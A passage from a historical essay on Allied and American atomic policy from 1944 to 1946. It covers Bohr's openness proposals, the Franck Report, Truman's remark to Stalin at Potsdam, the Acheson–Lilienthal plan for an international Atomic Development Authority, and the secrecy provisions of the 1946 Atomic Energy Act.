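Roosevelt's reasons for changing his mind, if he did, are uncertain. Frankfurter had been talking to him about the bomb for months, so Roosevelt's sudden alarm in September probably came from Churchill. Roosevelt also wanted a strong British Empire after the war and told Bush that he favored a complete exchange of atomic information with Britain. By Kimball's account, Roosevelt had known since September 1943 at the latest that Soviet spies had penetrated the project, so he did not think Stalin was ignorant of it. Kimball suggests that Roosevelt saw no need to decide anything about an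 untested weapon. If he told the Soviet government about the bomb and then refused to share it, he might start a quarrel without removing any of Stalin's suspicions.

### Churchill's case for secrecy

Churchill had better reasons for rejecting Bohr's proposal than his treatment of Bohr suggests. British scientists had done much to start the American project, but by early 1943 American officials were refusing to tell them its results. Churchill complained repeatedly and went to Washington that May with studies for an independent British bomb. In August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which restored the exchange. Under the agreement, neither country could use the bomb against others, or pass on information about it, without the other's consent. Britain had no large plants of its own, so the agreement was its main claim to the weapon. Churchill told Cherwell in a minute of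 27 May 1944, which Kimball quotes, that he was sure Britain could get no better terms. An approach to Stalin might have reopened those terms to negotiation.

He also saw the Soviet Union as a future threat. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, an official history, quotes his warning to Bush that if Britain and America did not cooperate, the Germans or the Russians could get the bomb first and use it for "international blackmail". Cherwell told the Americans that Britain valued the bomb mainly as a means of restraining the Soviet Union after the war. If Britain and America told Stalin about the project, he would have official confirmation at once and would only have to promise to cooperate in return. Bohr could not show that Stalin would keep that promise. Bohr had even told Roosevelt that any leaked news of American success had probably made other countries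 try harder.

Bohr's contacts also worried Churchill. In the middle of a war, Bohr had worked at Los Alamos, received an invitation to Moscow from Kapitza, and discussed the project with Frankfurter, a judge who had no clearance. Churchill had reason to make enquiries, but he could have learned that British intelligence had helped write the reply to Kapitza and that Anderson and Halifax had agreed to the talk with Frankfurter. He was right to fear a leak to the Russians, but Fuchs was the member of the British team responsible for it.

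Churchill's policy is much harder to defend over a longer period. He told Bohr that the bomb was only a bigger bomb, yet he wanted it in order to restrain a great power. The Soviet Union would make every effort to build a weapon that could do this, and the Hyde Park note contains no plan for what would happen once it succeeded. One could reply that even a few years of superiority were valuable, because the victors would be settling the future of Europe then. Kimball is unconvinced, pointing out that neither Churchill nor Roosevelt feared a Soviet attack just after the war, and he attributes their choice to hubris.

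### The Bush–Conant memorandum

Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park note to any of his advisers, but what he said on 22 September worried Bush, who thought that working too closely with Britain, without considering the rest of the world, might badly damage relations with Russia. Bush could not say so in front of Cherwell, but three days later he saw Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. In a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* printed by Atomic Archive, Bush wrote that the President seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". He told Stimson that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts to build its own bomb and end in a catastrophic war.

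Stimson urged Bush to put his views in writing, and Bush did so in a memorandum with James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee. They estimated that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organization, which would have unimpeded access to laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities worldwide.

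Bush and Conant were therefore asking for both open science and open installations, as Bohr did six months later in his March 1945 memorandum. They seem to have reached this position independently, since Bush was so confused about what Bohr wanted. Their agreement is useful support for Bohr, because they knew what the American plants had cost to build and still expected the lead to be short. The Soviet test came almost five years after their memorandum, so their estimate was not far off.

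Bush differed from Bohr about timing. He told Roosevelt that the government should disclose almost everything when the war ended or when it used the bomb. Bohr wanted to consult the Soviet Union before either event.

Neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the Bush–Conant plan to Roosevelt, who died in April 1945, so nobody rejected it. His successor, Harry Truman, had not known about the project and did not know about the Hyde Park note. The responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the note, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph that an officer had flown out to him. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study that looks for lessons for governing AI in the 1940s proposals, describe policymaking in these years as "muddling through", which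 fits this episode well.

### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

In early May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Bush and Conant were members, and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, represented Truman. Stimson had received Bohr's memoranda after Roosevelt's death.

The committee discussed the Soviet Union at length on 31 May. Oppenheimer, one of its four scientific advisers, suggested a free exchange of information about the peaceful uses of atomic energy. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), General George Marshall, the head of the army, proposed inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test. Byrnes preferred to push ahead with research and production as fast as possible, and expected the monopoly to make the Soviet Union more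 manageable. Groves thought the Russians would need twenty years to build a bomb. The committee tentatively followed Byrnes, deciding that the United States should stay ahead while it sought political agreements. Afterwards, Oppenheimer went to the British mission and tried to comfort Bohr, who "would not be comforted".

The members knew the lead was temporary. After hearing the next day from the companies that had built and run the plants, they estimated it at three to ten years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*. On 6 June Stimson outlined a possible agreement to Truman in which every country would make its atomic research public and an international committee would have full power to inspect. But he insisted that the United States should disclose no secrets until the controls were working. He admitted that the Russians might refuse, in which case America should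 have accumulated enough fissile material to protect itself. Stimson wanted much the same openness as Bush and Conant, but he wanted the Soviet Union to accept it before learning any secrets.

A committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, wrote its own proposal that month. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued on 11 June that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. They wrote that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and that a country with a fifth of the world's land almost certainly had uranium. They also argued that a larger stock of bombs would not save American cities from a surprise attack. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to catch up fully.

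The Franck group recommended showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before any use against Japan. If the United States used such a weapon on a city without warning, they thought, other countries would hardly trust its offer to give the weapon up. The demonstration would have disclosed the bomb's existence publicly, whereas Bohr wanted private talks first. The group also wanted a limited form of open installations. An international board might station agents at the mines to ration uranium ore, or nations could mine as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound.

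Part of the Franck Report supports secrecy. Franck and his colleagues wrote that if effective control looked unlikely, it would be better to postpone even a demonstration of the bomb, because it would start the arms race at once and America would gain from a delay. They expected easier methods of production to provide a substantial stock of bombs in five or six years. But they also recognized that enough news might leak to start the race anyway, and that continued secrecy would make other nations more suspicious. Their case for openness therefore depended on how likely an agreement was, a question that Bohr, who was optimistic, passed over.

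The committee's Scientific Panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence) did not support a demonstration. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, wrote on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Members of the committee had already rejected the idea over lunch on 31 May because the bomb might fail, or the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. These were serious objections to a demonstration as a way of making Japan surrender, but the Franck group was mainly concerned with what other countries would do afterwards.

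The panel was closer to Bohr on disclosure. It recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and asking them how they could all cooperate to improve international relations. The Interim Committee accepted a weaker version on 21 June. It advised that Truman tell the Russians that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan, and said he might suggest later talks to make the bomb "an aid to peace". Stimson gave Truman similar advice on 3 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*.

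### What Truman told Stalin at Potsdam

The first test succeeded on 16 July 1945, as the leaders were gathering at Potsdam, and it changed Churchill's attitude to disclosure. Stimson's diary for 22 July, printed in an *Editor's Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes Churchill as no longer worried about telling the Russians and inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. Churchill, Cherwell, Stimson and Stimson's aide agreed that it was advisable to tell the Russians at least that the work was going on. Churchill thus became willing to mention the weapon once it could serve as a threat, which Bohr had hoped to avoid by mentioning it early.

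After seeing the Soviet government up close, Stimson told Truman that no control organization could work if it had to rely on a state with a secret police and no civil liberties. He advised going slowly and considering how to use the American atomic monopoly to change the Soviet system.

On 24 July, at the end of a session, Truman walked round the table to speak to Stalin. No official record of the conversation has been found, but another *Editor's Note* from the Office of the Historian collects four accounts. Truman wrote that he "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force. According to Byrnes, who was repeating what Truman told him afterwards, Truman spoke of a new bomb that the United States would use very soon unless Japan surrendered. In both versions, Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it. Churchill watched from about five yards away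 and thought Stalin seemed delighted. Truman told Churchill that Stalin had "never asked a question".

None of the four accounts has Truman calling the weapon atomic or proposing later talks. He left out even the sentence about peace that the Interim Committee had suggested. Oppenheimer said the purpose was to spare the Americans the worst accusations of secrecy and double-dealing. Stalin's lack of interest is therefore poor evidence of how he would have answered Bohr's question of what each country would do to control such a weapon.

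### Stimson's proposal and the cabinet

Bohr, back in England, published the essence of his views in *The Times* on 11 August, five days after Hiroshima, without mentioning his approaches to the two leaders. Stimson changed his mind again. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, wrote on 11 September that the bomb could not be used to pressure the Soviet Union into reform. He thought the Russians would resent any such demand, making an agreement less likely. If the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and try harder to build a bomb.

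Stimson proposed approaching Moscow directly, after discussion with Britain. The United States would offer to stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might also impound the bombs it already had, provided that all three agreed never to use one without the consent of the others. They could also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France, China and the United Nations would come in later, because Stimson thought the Soviet Union would not take a proposal from a large conference seriously.

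Stimson also discussed the length of the lead, which Bohr had not estimated. He wrote that the Russians might need four years or twenty, but that this mattered much less than whether they were cooperative partners when they got the bomb. He admitted that approaching them was a gamble on their good faith and might help them get it a little sooner. He justified the gamble with a lesson from his own life, that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", which is sometimes good advice about people but a weak basis for an agreement with Stalin.

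Stimson's memorandum is close to Bohr's on trust and on the danger of appearing to threaten, but Stimson proposed very little openness. He mentioned neither inspection nor publication of research. The United States would have stopped making bombs in exchange for a Soviet promise it could not check. Bush and Conant's plan was stronger in this respect because their organization could have visited the plants.

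Stimson argued for his approach at a cabinet meeting on 21 September, the day he left Washington for good, and Truman then asked those present for their views. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, agreed with him entirely in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He reasoned that the monopoly would last twenty years at most and that policy should start from that fact. He added that Stimson had not recommended revealing to Russia how to produce atomic bombs, presumably because others had taken the proposal that way, much as Roosevelt and Churchill had misread Bohr.

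Byrnes opposed moving quickly and gave his reasons to Patterson and the Secretary of the Navy on 23 October. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) show Patterson defending Stimson's plan, saying it included exchange of information and a "right of visitation", although Stimson's memorandum does not mention visits. Byrnes replied that everything depended on free inspection at all times. He said that American representatives could hardly get around in Romania and Bulgaria, and that conditions in Russia were considerably worse. Oppenheimer had recently told Byrnes that the government should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes asked him whether full inspection was possible in the Soviet Union, and by Byrnes's account Oppenheimer finally admitted that the situation was "pretty bad".

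This was a serious objection to Bohr's plan as well as to Stimson's. Bohr had made control depend on a guaranteed right of supervision, and nothing in Soviet practice suggested that Stalin would grant one. But the objection only gave Byrnes grounds to expect a refusal, and he used it to justify not asking. He had wanted to use the monopoly as leverage since May, so inspection was probably not his only concern.

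Byrnes raised the subject with the Russians in December, after the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed to seek some form of control. He asked only whether they would support a United Nations commission to discuss it. Oppenheimer recalled that Byrnes had been rather afraid they would ask him how to make a bomb. The Russians were less eager to talk about it than he was and agreed to the commission.

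## The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946

The United Nations commission that Byrnes arranged with the Russians in December 1945 would need a proposal to discuss, and the United States did not have one. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee to study controls and safeguards. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired it, and the other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. They decided at their first meeting they could not judge safeguards without a plan, and on 23 January they asked five consultants to write one.

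Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed that an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Nations and private companies would be free to do other atomic work. The plan is usually named after Acheson and David Lilienthal. Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that supplied electricity in the American South, chaired the five consultants. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, Charles Thomas a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne the head of engineering policy at General Electric. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other four were managers at large technical organizations, which may help to explain why the group preferred an agency that mined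 ore and ran power plants to one that only policed others.

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article in a Los Alamos journal, describes Oppenheimer as the report's primary author. It also quotes Wellerstein's judgment that the plan's philosophy came largely from Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on something other than secrecy. Oppenheimer had discussed the bomb's future with Bohr at Los Alamos, so he is the most likely route by which Bohr's thinking reached the plan.

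The consultants worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and questioned scientists, industrial experts and geologists. At first they expected only to list alternatives with their strengths and weaknesses, but after about a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. Acheson's committee discussed two drafts with them, and Conant and Groves complained that the consultants had played down inspection too much. Acheson sent the final text to Byrnes on 17 March. The consultants called it "a place to begin", and the State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for public discussion, not as American policy.

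### Why inspection would not be enough

After Hiroshima, many people's first idea was to outlaw the bomb. Countries would promise not to make bombs but would keep their own mines, reactors and separation plants, and international inspectors would check compliance. The consultants began with this idea too, but they concluded unanimously that it offered "no prospect of security" (opening section, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

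The Acheson–Lilienthal report's technical objection to relying on inspection alone was that making atomic power and making bombs require many of the same steps. A reactor that produces heat for electricity can also produce plutonium, so an inspector who finds one running still has to work out what its owner intends to do with the plutonium. A country could also divert material at any point between the mine and the weapon, so inspectors would have to watch every stage and know as much about each as the people operating it. An agency that only inspected would soon fall behind, because its staff could not look for a process they had never heard of.

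The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. They cited an estimate that a single nationally run diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by passing a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would be foreigners who would question people of any rank, see industrial secrets, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. The job would also be dreary, and the consultants feared it would attract the kind of man who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition.

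A political objection underlay both of these. If every major country owned plants that it could turn to making bombs, each would have reason to suspect the others, and that suspicion would give it a motive to start a secret program. Inspection would do little to calm such fears, since every visit would be an open sign that the country was not trusted.

Bohr had expected a guaranteed right of supervision to be enough, but the consultants thought that control would fail even with that right if nations still owned the dangerous plants. Their technical argument is convincing, but some of their other arguments are weaker. Three hundred inspectors is not an impossible number for a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge, and few countries could have built one in 1946. Suspicion could also lead to cheating under any plan, including theirs, that left some doubt about what other countries were doing, though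 they could reasonably claim that their plan left much less to be suspicious about. They also kept inspection in their plan, calling it a vital part of any system.

### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations altogether. They did not want an international monopoly on all atomic energy, because they thought countries would find it hard to live under and would start to evade it. They therefore had to define which activities nations could still carry out.

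The Acheson–Lilienthal report called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning this material into a weapon. A plant that would need subtle alterations before it could help also counted as dangerous. An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators wanted. The chapter on this distinction, reproduced by Atomic Archive, classifies activities in the field as dangerous or safe. "Denatured" fuel is fissile material deliberately made unsuitable for bombs.

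| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Nations and private bodies | No danger to security |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Nations, under licence | Too little fuel, of the wrong quality, and too little power to make much new fissile material |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Nations, under licence and closer supervision | Turning one reactor's fuel into a few bombs would take two or three years |
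| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | These are the raw materials of every atomic explosive |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only | It produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The Authority only | They produce bomb material, even if they also supply power |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | It bears directly on making weapons |

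The consultants admitted that the large power reactors were on the borderline between safe and dangerous. They wanted to classify them as safe because otherwise private and national enterprise would have almost no part in atomic power. To misuse such a reactor, a country would have to shut it down, clean the fuel of its radioactive products, remove the substance that made it unsuitable for bombs, and build a weapons plant. Other countries would probably notice. The Authority would also check the design, so that nobody could replace the inert parts of the reactor with uranium or thorium and breed new fissile material.

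The safe reactors would depend on the dangerous ones for fuel, which only the Authority's plants could make. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. The Authority would therefore own about half of the world's atomic power, and it would hand over the electricity or steam to the country where each plant stood.

The consultants expected the division between safe and dangerous activities to change. A discovery might make a safe activity dangerous, so the Authority would have to keep reviewing which activities were safe. The consultants left open how it would take back an activity that a country had already built an industry on.

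### Denaturing and the correction of 9 April

Denaturing means mixing a fissile material with another isotope of the same element, which spoils it as an explosive but leaves it usable in a reactor. A country would need an isotope separation plant to recover the original material. The consultants wrote that nobody then knew how to make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the denaturant, but they warned that later developments might change this.

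Many people took this to mean that science had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. The technical facts were secret, so the government could not easily correct the mistake. Oppenheimer's attempts to explain denaturing in person did not always help. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*, he baffled congressmen at one briefing, who said they regretted that there was no simpler way to safeguard the peace.

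Groves then called together a group of leading Manhattan Project scientists, and the government released their statement on 9 April. It appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The twelve signers included Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg, and two members of the board of consultants, Oppenheimer and Thomas. They wrote that a system based on denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and pointed out that the consultants had never said it could.

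They also went further than the March text on both the material and the time needed to make bombs from it. In some cases, they wrote, a denatured material could still make a weapon, although a much less effective one. Building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had such plants would need only some months. Unless there was reasonable assurance that no hidden plants existed, it would be unwise to count on denaturing for even a year's delay.

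Denaturing therefore gave little protection unless the Authority could also find secret plants. A year later, in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, Oppenheimer (1947) told a United Nations committee that neither he nor, as far as he knew, any of his American colleagues could say how useful denaturants would be.

Denaturing uranium posed a further difficulty because uranium-238, the obvious substance to mix with uranium-235, is also the source of plutonium, which chemists can extract without separating isotopes. This is hard to reconcile with the consultants' statement that a safe power reactor would produce no new fissile material. The amounts of plutonium might have been small enough for supervisors to manage. But if denaturing had failed, the Authority would have had to reclassify the large power reactors as dangerous, which would have brought it close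 to the complete monopoly that the consultants wanted to avoid.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The Authority would first survey the world for uranium and thorium, own or lease every useful deposit, and run the mines and refineries. It would then take over or build the reactors and separation plants that made fissile material. It would lease denatured fuel to countries that wanted reactors, and the lease would give its staff the right to enter the buildings where those countries used the fuel. A charter agreed between governments would create the Authority within the United Nations. A United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

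Giving the Authority sole legal control would also make cheating much easier to recognize. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to discover where the ore was going. Under the Authority's monopoly, any other uranium mine would be a violation as soon as it opened. The consultants called such a mine a "red light" in the chapter on national rivalry that Atomic Archive reproduces. The same reasoning covered reactors and separation plants. The consultants wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", so an inspector would not need to prove what anyone intended.

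This is probably the best idea in the plan, and it partly solves the problem that defeated ordinary inspection, but it helps only when someone finds the mine or the plant. The consultants were somewhat inconsistent about how likely that was. In one chapter they wrote that a secret program large enough to be a threat "should be impossible to hide", since it would involve so many difficult undertakings. In another they wrote that they were claiming only that measures could reduce the danger, not that concealment was impossible. The second statement seems closer to the truth. The Manhattan Project had hidden what it was doing from most of its own employees, though it was helped by wartime censorship and the absence of foreign geologists travelling around the country.

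For places where the Authority had no right of entry, the consultants suggested a kind of search warrant. The Authority would present its evidence to an international body such as the International Court, and if the judges found it adequate, they would ask the suspected country to admit the Authority's representatives. The consultants thought this intruded little enough on national sovereignty to be practical, but conceded that it raised "a host of questions". One of them is what would happen if the country refused, though a refusal would at least be another warning.

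### Research as a way to keep inspectors competent

The consultants gave the Authority a large research program because they did not trust a pure police force to understand what it saw. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were easy to notice because they were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, but no law of nature required such plants to be that large or use that much power. If someone invented a small separation plant, inspectors trained to look for large ones would miss it. The Authority therefore had to be the first to know of any such invention, and the surest way was to employ people who were trying to make it.

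Research would also help the Authority attract better staff, because good engineers would want to join a growing industry and few would want to spend their careers auditing someone else's. The same people could then do both research and inspection. A reactor designer from the Authority would visit a national power plant to give engineering advice, which the operators would have reason to welcome, and while there would see whether anything was wrong. The Authority's ordinary work of producing and licensing electricity would also help it notice where large amounts of power were going, which mattered because separation plants used so much.

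The Authority could choose plant layouts and processes that were easy to audit, even if they were less efficient. It might leave a uranium deposit unmined if nobody could reliably account for the ore. A national owner would have little reason to do either.

Most surprisingly, the program included research on bombs. The consultants argued that nobody yet knew what kinds of atomic explosive were possible, and that without knowing this, an agency could not tell which materials it had to control. In his 1947 testimony, Oppenheimer said he thought one or two laboratories, out of perhaps half a dozen large ones in all, would be enough for this work. He also wanted the Authority to study whether it could detect secret plants by the radioactivity they gave off and reliably detect a bomb test in a remote area.

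However, the Authority would recruit scientists from many countries for this research, and they would go home knowing how to build reactors and perhaps bombs. The consultants accepted this because they did not think security could depend on ignorance for long. But it meant that the plan relied entirely on controlling the material.

### What would happen if a country seized its plants

The Authority could not defend its plants against the country where they stood. The consultants thought that a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a country that seized those on its own territory would gain no great advantage over others.

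Suppose the plan has been in full operation for some years. The Authority owns a plutonium reactor, a separation plant and a store of fissile material in one large country, and one night that country's soldiers occupy all three.

Other governments would know about a seizure almost at once, since the plants' international staff would be under arrest or on their way home. They would not need to argue about what it meant. In the chapter on organization, which Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants called such a seizure an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal" and attached great importance to signals that the public could understand.

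The country would not yet have any bombs. The Authority would have kept the store as small as good engineering allowed and denatured as much of it as possible. The country would have to remove the denaturant or make fresh material in the plants it had taken, and then build weapons. The consultants estimated that it would need a year or more to make enough bombs to significantly affect a war. Fuel from one of its own licensed power reactors would yield a few more bombs after two or three years, too late to matter much in the first phase.

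During that year, the other countries could prepare their defenses, go to war with ordinary weapons, or take over the Authority's plants on their own soil and start making bombs too. Those with plants would begin only slightly behind the aggressor. A government planning a seizure would know this and have less reason to try it.

The year depends on several conditions, and a careful aggressor would work on them beforehand. It could build a hidden separation plant, and the April statement suggests that denatured material would then delay it by only some months. It could also have its physicists design a bomb on paper, which nobody could detect. Countries without plants would have to rely on others. A country with a very strong army might also use the year to capture its neighbors' plants.

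Even if everything worked, the plan would only replace a surprise attack with a race that began in public, giving about a year's warning of a possible atomic war. This would have been a large improvement on a world of secret national programs, but the warning was useful only if other governments acted on it. The consultants left the response to those governments, "alone or in concert", and prescribed no punishment. Bernard Baruch added one when he presented the American plan to the United Nations in June.

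### Releasing American knowledge in stages

The United States would eventually have to give the Authority nearly everything it knew. The consultants wanted it to do so gradually, and Acheson's committee set out a possible order in the letter it sent with the plan, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History prints under the name of Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*:

1. During the United Nations discussions, the United States would release what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work.
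2. When governments had set up the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but no industrial know-how and nothing on how to construct a bomb.
3. When the Authority was ready to run production plants, it would receive the know-how for them.
4. When it took over research on explosives, at the last stage, it would learn how the bomb was built.

The worry was that a government might take part in the talks only to collect the information from the first stage. The consultants did not deny this. In the section on the transition (Atomic Archive's text), they wrote that theoretical knowledge would help a rival rule out methods that did not work and start several parts of the job at once. But they thought it might save a year or so, or no significant time, and that nobody could estimate this reliably without knowing how far the rival had got.

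Acheson's committee, which included Groves, gave a slightly more definite estimate. If a country had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb within five years, the first disclosures might shorten that time "by as much as a year". The committee seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could build one that quickly. It thought the disclosures would not save a slower program an appreciable amount of time.

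The consultants also argued for the first stage on the grounds that the United States would only be giving up secrets that its own experts wanted to release anyway, though it would release some of them earlier. In December 1945 a committee of seven scientists, including the wartime heads of the main laboratories, had advised the Manhattan Project on what it could safely declassify if there were no international control. The committee sorted the secrets into three classes. It wanted to release the first immediately and the second eventually, for the sake of America's own long-term security, and to keep the third secret. The consultants compared these classes with what the United Nations would need to know. Much of it was already public, some was in the first class, and the rest amounted to about a third of the items in the second.

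This suggests that the first stage would have given away little, and probably less than anyone on the committee realized. Fuchs had already told the Soviet Union a great deal about the design of the bomb, which the schedule kept for last. The later stages would have given away more, because the Soviet Union most lacked industrial know-how. By then, however, the Authority would have been surveying uranium deposits and taking control of them for some time.

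The consultants also warned against disclosing too little. Other countries' experts had to know enough about the whole field to see that the Americans had not withheld anything relevant, or they would have no reason to trust the plan. Releasing too little information to the Authority itself might prevent it "from ever coming to life".

Physical assets would be transferred in a similar way, beginning with raw materials. The bombs, the stockpiles, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos would eventually pass out of American control or lose their special position, but the consultants left the dates to negotiation. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the proposal, or even when the Authority began work. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have the plants on its territory and would be in a favorable position.

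### How close the plan was to Bohr's proposal

The consultants agreed with Bohr that secrecy was itself a cause of danger. If nations developed atomic energy separately and in secret, they wrote, "the very fact of secrecy would be a constant source of fear". They expected that no secrets about atomic energy would remain once the plan was in full operation. Like Bohr, they thought the American monopoly was bound to end, and they expected the situation to change profoundly in five to twenty years.

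The Acheson–Lilienthal report shared Bohr's view that control should apply to materials and plants, with knowledge left open. It turned this view into a system, starting from the fact that nobody could make an atomic explosive without uranium. In 1947 Oppenheimer saw little point in forbidding people to think about atomic explosives, since such a ban would be hard to enforce and general staffs would keep thinking about targets whatever anyone told them. But a competent agency would know where the nuclear fuel was, and could enforce control over it. He wanted "complete and absolute openness" between the Authority's laboratories and all others. In such a world, he thought, knowledge of atomic explosives was "more dangerous if not disseminated than it is if disseminated".

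Oppenheimer was describing a world in which the Authority already controlled the fuel, so his remark does not support publishing bomb designs without that control. The approach also depended on uranium being scarce enough to control. In 1946 experts knew of only a few rich deposits. By the 1950s, as Summerscales notes, prospectors had found that uranium was much more abundant, and owning all the mines was no longer practical. The Authority could still have controlled the separation plants and reactors, but it would have lost its earliest warning.

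The plan, however, called for less openness than Bohr did. The consultants wanted access to uranium deposits, licensed reactors and a few suspected sites, but not to industry and military preparations in general. They hoped the need for access would shrink as geologists ruled out one region after another. When McCloy suggested to Acheson's committee that the plan might be a way to change Russia's closed society, Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think atomic control could settle the basic quarrel between the United States and Russia. The plan's narrower aims perhaps made it easier to accept. It also relied less on trust than Bohr's proposal did, since the balance of plants among countries was supposed to protect a country even if its neighbor broke the agreement.

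The report differed most from Bohr's proposal in its treatment of the American advantage. Bohr had wanted an approach before the bomb existed, but the consultants were writing after Hiroshima, for a government that already had bombs and was making more. One of their six tests for a good plan was that if it failed, "any nation such as the United States" should still be relatively secure compared with any other. Not every country can be in that position at once, and during the transition the plan would have given it to the United States. The Authority's first task was to gain control of raw materials, which required access to other countries' territory. Its geologists might therefore have been working in the Soviet Union while American plants were still producing bombs.

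## How secrecy became law and the United Nations talks failed, 1946–1949

While the Acheson committee was drafting a plan to give an international agency most of what America knew about the atom, Congress was deciding how much of that knowledge Americans could share. The United Nations talks opened on 14 June 1946, and seven weeks later the United States had a secrecy law stricter than any it had previously used in peacetime.

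Most Americans favoured secrecy. In polls of September 1945, about 70 per cent opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although about 90 per cent expected that the secret would not last. Time's *International Heads Up* likewise described public opinion as "stridently against" giving up the American lead in production. These views are consistent, since a temporary lead can still seem worth keeping. Bohr's most familiar argument could achieve little here, because most people already accepted that the monopoly would end but did not conclude that the United States should bargain with it early.

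### The spy scare of February 1946

A bill introduced in Congress in October 1945, with the War Department's backing, gave the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put a civilian commission in charge. On 2 February 1946, Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon that the commission should be able to immediately carry out any international agreement on inspection or sharing information.

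The next day the columnist Drew Pearson told his radio audience about a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with documents five months earlier, and the Canadian, British and American governments had kept his defection secret. Canada began arresting suspects in the middle of the month. The ring's sources included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada.

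The source of the press story is uncertain. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history, Wilson (2021) writes that Groves chose to leak information about the spy ring just as the congressional committee was drafting the law. Groves had a motive, because he wanted tight controls. But Wilson does not give his evidence, and officials in three countries had known about Gouzenko for months, so Groves may not have been the only source.

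Wilson adds that without the leak the category of Restricted Data might never have existed. This is possible, but Congress and most voters were already reluctant to let atomic information circulate. The scare probably made the law harsher. During the revisions, a section of McMahon's bill on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control".

Congress could have concluded from the spy ring that secrecy didn't work, since the Soviet Union had obtained information in spite of it during the war. But the leak of some information was a poor reason to publish the rest, and in 1946 the United States still knew a great deal about production that others did not.

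### How Restricted Data works

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the government's atomic program and made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exceptions were data the Commission decided it could safely publish.

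Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government releases it, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it. In principle, a university physicist who thought of a cheaper way to separate uranium could break the law by telling a colleague, even if the physicist had no government money and no access to secret papers. The maximum penalty for passing on such data to injure the United States was death.

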